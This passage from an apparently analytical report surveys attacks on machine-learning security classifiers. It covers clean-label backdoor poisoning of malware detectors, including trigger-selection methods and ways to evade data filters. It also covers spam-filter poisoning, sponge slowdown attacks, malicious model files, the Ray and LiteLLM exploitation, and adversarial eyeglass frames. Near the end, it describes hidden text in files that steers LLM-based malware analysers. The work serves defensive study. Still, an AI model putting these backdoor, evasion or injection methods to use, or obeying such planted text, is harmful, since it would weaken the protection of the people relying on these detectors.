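
### Poisoning with correct labels

Severi and colleagues avoided this problem by uploading harmless files that carry the trigger. These files are correctly labeled "harmless", so researchers call this a clean-label attack.

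A toy detector shows why poisoning can work. It gives each property of a file a weight of ln(p/q), where p is the share of harmful training files with the property and q is the share of harmless ones. The vendor trains it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless files, and an unusual version number appears in one of each. Both shares are 0.002, so the weight is 0. The attacker then uploads ten harmless programs with that version number, so 11 of the 510 harmless files now have it. This raises q to about 0.022 and lowers the weight to about −2.4. The ransomware that scored 1.0 in the earlier four-feature example would score −1.4 with this version number, and the detector would let it through.

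The ten files make up about 1% of the training data, and every label is correct. A common property would have helped the attacker far less. If half the files of each kind already had it, adding ten harmless files with it would lower its weight only to about −0.02. Rare values are therefore more effective for the attacker, but a sudden group of files with the same rare value is also easy to find.

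### Choosing the trigger

Real detectors have thousands of features, so the attacker needs a way to choose among them. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, which splits a model's score for a file into contributions from each feature. Positive contributions push the score towards "harmful" and negative ones towards "harmless". Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how much the model relies on it.

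The attacker then picks a value for each chosen feature. One method takes the rarest value in the data. A stealthier method builds the trigger one feature at a time. It finds the feature that points most strongly to "harmless", picks a common value that also points that way, and discards every file without that value. It then repeats the search on the remaining files. Hundreds or thousands of real harmless programs may already have the resulting combination, so the poisoned files blend in with them.

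Most of the experiments used EMBER, a public collection of features from 1.1 million Windows programs, with 600,000 labelled examples for training. Severi and colleagues attacked a LightGBM tree ensemble and a neural network they called EmberNN. They also attacked a detector for PDF files and the Android detector Drebin. The table shows how much of the malware that the unpoisoned model had caught got through once it carried the trigger.

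| Model | What the attacker could do | Poisoned share | Malware that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Set any 8 features | 0.25% | 69% |
| LightGBM | Set any 8 features | 1% | 97% |
| EmberNN | Set any 32 features, stealthy method | 1% | 95% |
| LightGBM | Set 17 realistic features, learn about the model only through queries | 1% | 55% |
| LightGBM | Set 17 realistic features, stealthy method | 1% | 17% |
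| PDF detector | Set 30 features, stealthy method | 1.5% | 79% |
| Drebin | Set 30 features, stealthy method | 2% | 57% |

The 97% result assumes that the attacker can set any of 2,351 features. For most of them, the extractor hashes items such as text strings into numbered bins, and working backwards from the bins to a program is very hard. Severi and colleagues dropped these hashed features and others that depend on one another. They kept 17 that their tool could change in a real program, including file size, the timestamp and the number of web addresses. Limited to these 17, the stealthy method got about one in six malicious files past LightGBM and slightly fewer past EmberNN.

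Routine tests would not reveal any of this. When the attacker could set any feature, LightGBM's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and its false alarms barely increased.

The researchers also checked whether altered programs still worked. They tried to add the LightGBM trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, then ran the altered programs for up to two minutes in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records a program's behaviour. They succeeded in adding the trigger to 75 of the harmless programs, and all 75 still looked harmless. Only 47 of the malicious programs both accepted the trigger and still behaved maliciously. Most failures happened because the program was already larger than the file size the trigger required. A malware author could avoid this problem by writing the program to fit that size from the start.

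This work is at stage 2. The PDF experiment is the clearest case, because the researchers edited actual documents and then re-extracted the features. They did not try to poison a commercial product, possibly because a realistic test would put poisoned files into feeds that many vendors share, which could weaken the protection of real customers. The lack of a stage 3 result may therefore be due more to research ethics than to difficulty.

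### Strong triggers and hidden triggers

A vendor can search its training data for suspicious files before using it. Severi and colleagues tried Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for data points that are unusually easy to separate from the rest. Using the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 poisoned files from the rare-value attack on LightGBM, but it also discarded about 11,000 genuine harmless files out of 300,000. It found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files from the stealthy attack, which was the weaker of the two.

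Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested whether an attacker has to accept that trade-off. They poisoned 1% of the training data for LightGBM models trained on the 2018 and 2024 editions of EMBER, using the same trigger features each time and varying only their values. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of triggered malware that evaded the model, and the second is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest detected.

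| How the attacker picks values | EMBER 2018 | EMBER 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Values with little influence that occur together in real files | 79% / 1% | 99% / 10% |
| Values near the top of each feature's usual range | 94% / 6% | 93% / 29% |
| Values from a typical harmless file | 43% / 0% | 67% / 0% |

An attacker can apparently hide most of the poisoned files and keep most of the attack's effect. Rare values have the highest success rates, but those rates come from models trained on every poisoned file, and a vendor that ran the filter first would have removed all of those files.

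The figures in the table also depend on poisoning harmless files that resemble malware. These lie close to the boundary between the two classes, where extra examples influence the model most. When Utomo and colleagues picked harmless files at random, no method got more than 18% of malware past the 2024 model. Some results also varied widely between runs. The 79% figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The researchers altered only feature values and built no working programs, so their results are at stage 1.

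### A backdoor for one malware family

The attack by Severi and colleagues lets through any malware with the trigger, which gives defenders a broad effect to look for. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) hid the backdoor by making it work for fewer files. They reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone's malware but their own.

Yang and colleagues first showed that a defender could detect the stealthy backdoor attack by Severi and colleagues. They used MNTD, which inspects finished models instead of training files. The defender trains thousands of practice models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another model to distinguish the two groups by their answers. MNTD scored 0.919 against this attack, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

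In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, malware gets through only if it has both the trigger and the traits that the attacker's own family shares. The attacker never has to list those traits. A program looks for a set of features m, to be switched on in a file, that minimises

λ₁l₁ + λ₂l₂ + λ₃l₃ + λ₄‖m‖₁.

Here l₁ is large if the detector still catches the attacker's malware when it carries the trigger, l₂ is large if the detector misses other malware with the trigger, and l₃ is large if it flags harmless files with the trigger. The last term counts the features in the trigger, and the λ values set the importance of each aim. Testing a trigger requires a backdoored model, and training that model requires a trigger, so the program alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local model.

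Yang and colleagues tested this on about 150,000 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 harmless apps. Across ten malware families, the trigger let through 74% to 98% of apps from the family it was meant to protect. It also let through 9% to 66% of other malware, so the protection was only partly selective. That was still enough to defeat MNTD, which scored 0.52 to 0.55 on the three families tested, compared with 0.96 on the same Android data against an ordinary backdoor that protects all malware.

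The researchers then restricted the trigger to features they could produce with code taken from harmless apps, extending the method that Pierazzi and colleagues had used for evasion. Even with the side effects of the added code included, between 79% and 93% of apps from the three families still got past the classifier.

The experiment doesn't show how long such a backdoor lasts, which an attacker would want to know. Yang and colleagues divided their data at random, not by date, to exclude the effect of changes in software over time. A real attacker would poison the data now and use the malware months later, when both harmless and malicious apps have changed.

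### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Spammers can poison training data more easily than malware authors can because email users supply some of the labels. When someone marks a message as "not spam", the filter may treat that report as a training example, and a spammer can open accounts and mark their own messages the same way.

Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in a 2018 blog post, *Attacks against machine learning*, that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

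This is good evidence of stage 4 for data poisoning against spam filters. The attackers were real, the product was in use, mass false reports are hard to explain as an accident, and the account comes from the company that ran the filter. But Bursztein published a chart without data that outsiders could check, and he called these events attempts without saying that any changed which messages got through. The entry should read "used, effect unknown".

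He recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. If 1,000 fake accounts each submit 500 false reports, the filter receives 500,000 wrong labels, but a limit of five reports per account reduces this to 5,000. He also advises running a new model alongside the old one on the same traffic, and refusing to release a model that fails on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Both checks would probably reveal a filter that had become more lenient in general, but they could easily miss a backdoor, because the messages they use are unlikely to contain the secret trigger.

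Ten years earlier, in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless. SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. They also prevented chosen victims from receiving particular emails. An attacker doesn't necessarily need false labels, because a filter that learns from correctly labeled spam stuffed with ordinary words may start to block ordinary mail.

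### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

In the other well-known case, from the ATLAS catalogue, McAfee's threat researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples' code was between 74% and 98% alike, and all had the same compile time. Someone had produced them from one original file using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors began to classify them as the same ransomware family. Hack Liberty, a code-hosting site, has a copy of the record's early wording.

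The early record lists the result as the poisoning of the machine learning models that identify this family. The vendors mislabelled broken files, but the record contains no evidence that anyone trained a model on those files or that a model became worse. It names Christiaan Beek of McAfee as the reporter and lists the source as "None".

Other databases list the case without independent confirmation. AVID (2023) credits the same McAfee team, and PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* labels it an "Incident" with an unknown actor. The uploader may have been a criminal, a researcher or someone trying out a new tool. It is also unclear how a criminal would benefit. The files were labelled "harmful", so a model trained on them would not learn to pass the ransomware as harmless, though it might become worse at recognizing the ransomware family or raise false alarms elsewhere.

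The case therefore belongs under "unknown", not stage 4. But it supports one part of the argument by Severi and colleagues, because it shows that an outsider could flood a shared feed with manufactured files and that several vendors would give them questionable labels.

### Has anyone planted a backdoor?

Neither case involved a backdoor. The spammers wanted Gmail's filter to accept more spam in general, and nobody found a trigger in the ransomware files.

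The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) rates training data poisoning as "Realized", its level for techniques used in real incidents. One attack listed under that technique was by Twitter users who taught racist language to Tay, which was a Microsoft chatbot and not a security classifier. *ATLAS* gives a lower rating, "Demonstrated", to its separate entry for poisoned models. It rates malware hidden in model files as "Realized", but that malware is code that runs on the victim's computer, not a rule the model learned in training.

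One of the catalogue's demonstrations comes close to a real backdoor attack. Researchers extracted models from Android apps in Google's app store, including safety-critical ones, and added a small network that overrides the model's output when a chosen object appears in the camera's view. They edited the finished models instead of poisoning training data, and a real attacker would still have to get the altered app onto victims' phones.

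Public evidence confirms that attackers have tried to poison a deployed security classifier, but not that anyone has put a backdoor in one. Backdoors against malware detectors remain at stage 2.

### What stands in the way

A backdoor takes a long time to benefit the attacker, who has to prepare the harmless files, upload them, and wait for the vendor to collect data, train a model and send it to customers. Until then, the attacker earns nothing and gets no sign of whether the plan is working. The only direct test is to try malware with the trigger on the finished product, and if the product catches it, analysts get a sample of the trigger.

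Attackers also don't know which data a vendor uses. The vendor may ignore a given feed, take a small sample from it, or rely more on private files. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack requires knowledge of the detector's features. A larger training set also takes more files to poison, if the required share stays the same. One per cent of EMBER's training set is 6,000 files, but one per cent of 50 million files is 500,000. Even the 0.1% used in *Jigsaw Puzzle* would come to 50,000 files at that size.

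Label checks should stop an attacker from passing malware off as harmless training data, but they can miss a harmless file that contains a trigger, because its label is correct. Severi and colleagues scanned their altered harmless programs with products from ESET and Norton, and neither product changed its verdict on any of them. Labelling rules can still exclude some poisoned files. Yang and colleagues, for example, followed earlier studies in discarding any app that between one and three antivirus engines had flagged. Under that rule, a harmless app would be discarded if its trigger caused even one engine to flag it.

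Retraining can weaken a backdoor by diluting the poison. Suppose 6,000 poisoned files make up 1% of a training set, and the vendor adds 600,000 clean files a month without removing old ones. The poisoned share falls to 0.5% after one month and 0.25% after three. In the experiments on LightGBM with an eight-feature trigger, 97% of triggered malware got through at a 1% share, about 90% at 0.5%, and about 69% at 0.25%. Dilution alone may therefore be slow, though a vendor that drops old data would remove the poison.

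Captured malware is a more serious threat to the attacker. In the toy detector, ten poisoned files gave the odd version number a weight of −2.4. If the vendor catches ten malicious files with the same version number and adds them to the training data, the number appears in 11 of 510 harmful files and 11 of 510 harmless ones, and its weight returns to 0. A criminal group is therefore likely to lose a backdoor sooner if it uses it more widely.

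### Patient attackers and missing evidence

These obstacles matter most to criminals who need working malware this month. A state intelligence service may plan to spy on the same ministries for years and can accept preparing several attacks that never work. It may need to get only a few files past a detector, which gives the vendor few samples to learn from. It can also write malware to fit the trigger from the start and needs to protect only its own, which is the situation *Jigsaw Puzzle* assumes. A state could still prefer other methods, since a backdoor is unreliable and other layers of the product may catch the malware. But delay and cost are less likely to deter a state than a criminal gang.

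The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such attacker has tried. Backdoors can go unreported for the same reasons as evasion. The poisoned files also do no harm, so nobody has a reason to investigate them, and outside researchers can't examine a vendor's training data.

The earlier formula for unreported attacks shows that a lack of reports is weak evidence that there are no backdoors. If states have planted three backdoors and each has a 5% chance of producing a public report, the probability of no report is 0.95³, or about 86%. A lack of reports would be almost as likely as if there were no backdoors. Mass reporting of spam is different because it has to be large to have any effect and leaves evidence in the mail provider's own records.

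A vendor that has kept its old training data could look for evidence of poisoning when it finds malware that its detector missed. It can search for unusual combinations of features that the malware shares with a group of harmless files uploaded earlier, then retrain the model without those files and score the malware again. If the new model detects the malware, those files helped it evade the old model, and the upload records may show whether the files came from the same source.

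## Slowing classifiers down and exploiting flaws in machine learning software

Evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks all aim to make a classifier assign the wrong label. An attacker can also slow the classifier down or attack the program that runs it. In their 2021 survey, Rosenberg and colleagues listed both ideas as research gaps because researchers had tried them on image models but not on malware classifiers. They believed it was "only a matter of time" before attackers used slowdown attacks in cyber security, for example by writing Windows programs that take very long to classify. They also expected attackers to exploit bugs in the software that trains and runs models.

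By 2026, attackers were exploiting machine learning software, although the known targets were mostly not security products. Slow-to-classify malware was still only an idea.

### Searching for a slow input

A neural network can take much more time and energy to process one input than another of the same size. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sponge Examples* how to find inputs that take more of both. An attacker who can only time the model's answers uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. The algorithm starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how long the model takes on each, and keeps the slowest tenth. It then combines these in pairs, joining the left part of one sentence to the right part of another or mixing the pixels of two images. After changing a few words or pixels at random, it measures the new pool and repeats the process.

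An attacker with white-box access to an image model can use gradients instead. If aₗ is the list of values that layer l of the network produces, the attack program changes the image to minimise

−Σ ‖aₗ‖₂,

where ‖aₗ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. This pushes up the values in every layer at once, so fewer of them are zero. Suppose a layer produces (0, 0, 3, 0). A chip that skips zeros does one multiplication for each neuron in the next layer. If the attacker changes the values to (1, 2, 3, 1), it does four. Shumailov and colleagues used this method only on images, because words are discrete and have no gradient to follow.

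The black-box search can be very slow. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that it gets slower as it progresses, because each better sponge example takes longer to test. For images, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) studied how pictures with uniform surfaces affect a network, and used the results to design simpler attacks that work about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

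### Which models can be slowed

Language models are the easiest to slow down, partly because they split text into pieces called tokens, and strange words need more tokens than familiar ones. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, and one typing error raises that to seven. A string of the same length with a slash after every letter becomes 16 tokens.

An attacker can also slow a model down by making its output longer. A translation model generates one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text, and each extra token requires running the model again. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens. If a translation normally takes 20 tokens, an attack that extends it to a 500-token limit multiplies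 the number of steps by 25.

Some image systems also do more work on some inputs than on others. An early-exit network stops once its confidence score is high enough, so an attacker can slow it with inputs that keep the score low. An object detector proposes many boxes that might contain an object, then compares them to remove duplicates. One attack described by Gu and colleagues raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, which increased the total processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

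An attacker has far fewer ways to make an ordinary image classifier do extra work. The classifier resizes every picture to the same dimensions and passes it through the same layers, so the attacker can only reduce the number of zeros among the values those layers compute. In the revised version of their paper, Shumailov and colleagues increased the energy use of such models by 1% to 3% in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros. The difference was too small to observe reliably on a standard graphics processor.

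### The "10 to 200 times" figure

Rosenberg and colleagues described sponge examples as an advance in computer vision and reported that these inputs need 10 to 200 times the resources of a regular input. That range comes from the abstract of the first version of *Sponge Examples*, where it covers vision and language models together. In the body of that version, Shumailov and colleagues reported that energy use rose by up to 200 times on language tasks but by at most 8% on image tasks. Their revised version gives a typical increase of about 30 times for language models.

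The mistake affects the forecast for malware detectors. Image classifiers hardly slowed down at all, and a detector that reads a fixed amount of data has more in common with them, so it may not slow down much either. If image classifiers had slowed down a hundredfold, malware detectors might well do the same.

The revised paper also describes an attack on a commercial product, Microsoft's Azure translator. Inputs of only 50 characters raised its response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. Gu and colleagues warn that a large ratio may reflect a tiny starting value, so the 6-second delay is more informative than the ratio. The experiment places sponge examples at stage 3 for attacks on translation services, which are not security classifiers.

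### Programs that take very long to classify

As of 2026, no one appears to have published a sponge attack on a malware or network detector, though a minor paper could easily have gone unnoticed. A September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues covers vehicle vision systems, neural networks that adapt how much computation they use, and language models and the agents built on them, but security classifiers are not among its subjects.

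The design of many detectors helps explain this. Magika, Gmail's file-type detector, reads no more of a huge file than of a small one. An intrusion detector that works on flow records receives the same number of measurements for every connection. A tree ensemble applies a limited number of tests to each input. An attacker has little chance of making any of these models run much longer.

The model is also only one part of a security product. Gu and colleagues give a formula for how much a slower part delays the whole system, if the parts run one after another:

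total slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1).

Here f is the part's normal share of the running time and A is how many times slower the attack makes it. Suppose a neural network accounts for 5% of the time a mail scanner spends on an attachment. Making the network 30 times slower makes the whole scan only 1 + 0.05 × 29 = 2.45 times slower. If a scan normally takes 0.2 seconds and the scanner gives up after 2 seconds, the attacker would have to make the network more than 181 times slower to make the scanner give up.

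Shumailov and colleagues proposed a time limit as a defence. The developer measures how long ordinary inputs take and sets a cut-off above that, and the software returns an error for anything slower. In a security product, this stops the malware author only if the product then blocks the file. If it lets the file through to avoid delaying customers, the file has evaded the scanner. Similarly, an overloaded intrusion detector that drops packets can't inspect them, so an attack might pass unseen.

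Malware can exploit a time limit more simply by waiting. If a sandbox watches each program for two minutes, the malware can wait ten before doing anything harmful. Malware authors have long used this trick, which needs no knowledge of any model. Rosenberg and colleagues note that attacks that exhaust a system's resources are very common in security. Their examples are zip bombs, which are small archives that expand to an enormous size when opened, and floods of traffic sent to websites.

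Even against language models, a careful search is not always worth the effort. In one test of language understanding by Shumailov and colleagues, random text of 50 characters took about 10 times as long to process as natural text, while sponge examples found by searching took about 20 times as long. The search mattered more for an English-to-German translator, where random text took 1.5 times as long and sponge examples 24 times. But the attacker has to be able to measure the target. Sponge examples prepared on one translation model and sent to three others without any measurements took only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long as natural text on a graphics processor, compared with 43 times on the original model.

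Sponge examples have one advantage over a flood of requests. Gu and colleagues explain that they can get past limits on the number and size of requests because each is a valid request of ordinary size. This could help someone attacking a well-defended online service, but it is little use to a thief who wants to get one file past one scanner.

The language models that some analysts now use to examine suspicious files are a more promising target, because their answers vary in length and some models write out long chains of reasoning first. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that hide text in documents to make such a model reason for longer, and report that one innocent-looking prompt can trigger tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The Gaslight malware already contained text aimed at AI-based analysis, though its purpose was to cut the analysis short. An attacker who can write that kind of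 text could also try to prolong the analysis, and if the model's output length is limited, the report would then be left unfinished.

### Breaking the software instead of fooling the model

A sponge example exploits calculations that the model is supposed to do, whereas an attack on the surrounding software exploits a programming error or an unsafe setting. If a developer replaces the model with one that has different weights, an adversarial example may stop working, but a software attack will usually still work because it doesn't depend on the weights. The developer can fix a software flaw with a patch, without retraining the model.

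Memory errors are a common flaw in software that reads images. Suppose a file's header describes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels at one byte each, so the program reserves 10,000 bytes of memory. The file contains 12,000 bytes, and the program copies them all without checking the size. The last 2,000 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If they overwrite the model's answer, the attacker may be able to change the label directly. If they overwrite the address of the program's next instruction, the attacker may be able to take control of the computer.

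Rosenberg and colleagues cite two studies that found exploitable flaws. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues found flaws in OpenCV, which processes images, in the general machine learning package scikit-learn, and in Malheur. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues reported vulnerabilities in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular packages for building neural networks. Attackers could use such flaws to crash a program, take it over or make it misclassify an input.

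Malheur, a research tool that groups unknown malware by behaviour, is at least closely related to a malware classifier. The flaw in it therefore weakens the survey's claim that nobody had demonstrated these attacks against malware classifiers. The gap was already smaller in 2021 than the survey suggested, although a flaw in a research tool is little evidence of similar flaws in commercial products.

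### Model files that run code

Developers often download ready-made models, and some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. Many machine learning tools have saved models in pickle, a standard Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore add a command that downloads malware, and the model's weights may still be normal. Safer formats store only the weights and a description of their layout.

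*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists code injection and energy-latency attacks as two of eleven separate types of attack. It notes that a widely used classification by NIST, the American standards agency, includes energy-latency attacks but not code injection. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes both. A forecaster who relied only on the NIST list would have found sponge examples covered but not malicious model files.

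Malicious files have appeared on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models there that contained potentially harmful code. One would have given an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it, but JFrog acknowledged that the uploader might have been a researcher. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models packaged so that the site's scanner missed the malicious code inside them. ReversingLabs thought the models were more likely a test of the method than part of an active campaign.

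These two reports show that people uploaded working malicious files to a public site. They are weaker evidence of crime, because neither identifies a victim and the uploaders may have been testing. The scanner that missed the two models in 2025 worked by checking for function calls on a list of dangerous ones, so even that evasion was not an attack on a machine learning model.

### Exposed Ray servers

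The evidence of harm is stronger for Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers. Users submit code for those computers to run through an interface that, in the versions attacked, did not require a password. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it had instructed customers to run Ray only inside a trusted network. Some customers left Ray open to the internet anyway.

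In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray servers since September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. Attackers stole passwords and access keys and used the victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised Ray servers to search for others to infect.

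The mining programs are good evidence of intent, since a researcher testing for a weakness has no reason to leave one running on a stranger's server. This puts attacks on AI infrastructure at stage 4. The attackers wanted computing power and credentials, and there is no sign that they cared what the victims' models did.

### LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company's programs use language models from many providers through one interface. It holds the company's access keys for all of those providers, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers exploited two flaws in it during 2026.

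The first, CVE-2026-42208, was an SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. LiteLLM looked up each user's key in a database to check it, but did not safely separate the submitted text from its own command. An attacker could therefore read the database and possibly change it. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting the flaw at the end of April, days after it became public. CISA, the American government's cyber security agency, added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

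The second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone with a valid login run commands on the computer hosting LiteLLM. The Hacker News (2026) traces it to two functions for previewing a connection to an outside tool before saving it. Both accepted a full set of start-up instructions from the user, including the command to run. The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV* reports that CISA added it to the catalogue on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. The article also warns that attackers could use the flaw to steal every provider key the gateway held.

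Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* also treats the listing as confirmation of attacks. All three reports on the second flaw rely on CISA, so they count as one source, though a good one, because CISA requires evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw. The listings therefore support placing attacks on AI gateways at stage 4, but they don't identify the attackers or victims, or show what the attackers gained.

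### Did familiar skills make the difference?

The cases involving malicious model files, Ray and LiteLLM concerned general AI infrastructure, and none involved a security classifier. An attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could have carried out any of them. SQL injection is decades old, a model file that runs code resembles an office document with a harmful macro, and finding an exposed Ray server takes the same kind of internet scan as finding an exposed database. Software attacks may have come first because they suited the skills and tools that attackers already had.

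The first LiteLLM attacks fit this explanation. Attackers exploited the flaw within days, which would be surprising if they had needed to learn a new field. But familiar skills can't be the whole explanation, because some slowdown attacks are easy too. Anyone can send random text to a language model, and in one test by Shumailov and colleagues, random text caused half the slowdown of a proper sponge example. If skill were the main obstacle, this crude attack should have become common.

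The reward for an attack probably matters at least as much as whether attackers already have the skills for it. An attacker who takes over a Ray server can mine cryptocurrency on it, and stolen keys give access to paid accounts. Slowing down a malware detector earns nothing unless the delay also lets the malware through. The software attacks were both familiar and profitable, so the effects of skill and reward are hard to separate. A better test would be a profitable attack that needs unfamiliar skills. If criminals learned those skills quickly, familiarity would look less important.

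Part of the difference may also come from reporting. A software flaw gets a number, a patch and sometimes an entry in a government catalogue, and investigators can search their logs for attempts to exploit it. Nobody keeps a similar catalogue of sponge examples, and an operator who sees a slow response may blame a busy server. The public record would therefore contain more software attacks even if both kinds were equally common, though they probably aren't, because attackers lack a motive to slow classifiers down.

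None of this explains why the known attacks hit infrastructure rather than the security classifiers that the survey had predicted. A likely reason is that infrastructure is more exposed. Attackers can find Ray and LiteLLM servers by scanning the internet, but they can usually reach the model inside a malware scanner only by sending it a file. They do attack scanners that way. In January 2021, Microsoft fixed a memory error in the scanning engine of its Defender antivirus that attackers were already exploiting. The error was in conventional code for unpacking files, which a scanner needs whether or not it uses machine learning.

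## Image classifiers that serve as security controls

Some security classifiers take pictures as input. A face check decides whether the person in front of a camera is an authorised user, some phishing detectors look for the logos of well-known brands, and social media sites scan uploads for banned images. An attacker fooling one of these doesn't have to rebuild a program to match a new list of feature values, because those values are the pixels. These controls therefore provide a test of one explanation for why security lags behind image research. If criminals have neglected optimised attacks mainly because they are hard to turn into working malware or network traffic, criminals should have adopted them first against these controls.

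An attack is optimised, in this sense, if a program searched for changes to the input that would alter a model's answer, usually by following a gradient. Blur, random noise, stickers, replayed video and synthetic faces can fool the same controls without such a search.

Attackers also differ in how much of the image they control. A spammer uploads the image file and a phisher designs the whole page, so both can set every pixel, but someone standing in front of a door camera can change only their own appearance.

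### Printed eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition by wearing real eyeglass frames with printed coloured patterns glued to them. They tried to make the model either mistake the wearer for anyone else ("dodging") or recognise the wearer as one chosen person ("impersonation").

The researchers first let the attack change any pixel of the face in a digital photograph. It always succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would have obscured it. They therefore confined the changes to eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the picture and can carry strong colours without looking odd.

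The attack program starts with frames of a single colour, places them on a photograph of the wearer, and uses the gradient to adjust the colours, for up to 300 rounds. In each round it shifts the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern still works when the glasses slip. For impersonation, it looks for the pattern r that minimises

Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r).

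The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, and t is the person to impersonate. TV, the total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. In a single row, the values 10, 12, 14 have a total variation of 4, while 0, 20, 0 have 40. A camera would probably blur the second row, so the formula penalises it more. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together a colour's distances from 30 colours the printer can produce, so it is zero for an exact match and large for a colour far from all of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. The search could take more than four hours on a laptop, and printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents.

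Three of the researchers wore the frames to attack two networks whose parameters they knew, one trained on ten people and the other on 143. A careful operator might require a minimum confidence, so the last column includes only impersonations with confidence above 0.85 on the ten-person network and above 0.90 on the 143-person network.

| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
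|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 people | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 people | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 people | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |

How well impersonation worked depended heavily on who was imitating whom. Wearer C also needed larger frames to fool the smaller network, because the ordinary size never worked for him. He was the only one of the ten people it was trained to recognize who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network may have associated glasses with him.

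The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. These conditions are closer to those of a camera at an indoor door than those of a street camera. The attack is at stage 2 because it used real objects against the researchers' own models.

Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that returned the three most likely people with a confidence score for each. Their program tested 25 patterns at a time and moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. If the target was not among the three names, the program first aimed for someone who was, because this could bring the target into the top three. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, and the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134.

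Those numbers are weak evidence about the face check at a bank. The researchers had trained the Face++ model on only ten people, so the target had a good chance of appearing among the three names it returned. They also edited the frames into digital photographs instead of printing them. A product that answers only yes or no would give the search much less information. In the dodging test on Face++, randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several photographs, without any optimisation.

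Researchers have since extended the method to other cameras. Many access control systems use near-infrared cameras, which people had assumed were safer because their images vary less than those from ordinary cameras. Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested that assumption in *Accessorize in the Dark* with attacks adapted to near-infrared cameras.

Video makes a printed pattern harder to use. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on tests of deployed systems with millions of users, in which they had full access to the software. They found that physical adversarial objects were unstable on video. The model's output was close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others, and a defender could treat this inconsistency as a warning. They also point out that an attacker who can alter the pixels directly can replace the picture instead.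 The eyeglass attack is therefore most useful to someone who has to walk past a camera they can't tamper with, in front of people who would notice a mask.

### Altered logos in the laboratory

A phisher who imitates a company usually copies its logo. Logo-based detectors find the logo in a screenshot of a web page, identify the brand, and compare the page's address with the brand's real one. A page that shows PayPal's logo at an address unconnected to PayPal is probably phishing. If the detector can't match the logo to a protected brand with enough confidence, it treats the page as harmless to avoid false alarms.

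The attacker therefore only has to reduce the model's confidence. Suppose the detector requires a similarity of 0.83 to declare a match, and the genuine logo scores 0.92. If a slightly altered logo scores 0.78, the detector lets the page through, even if no person can see the difference.

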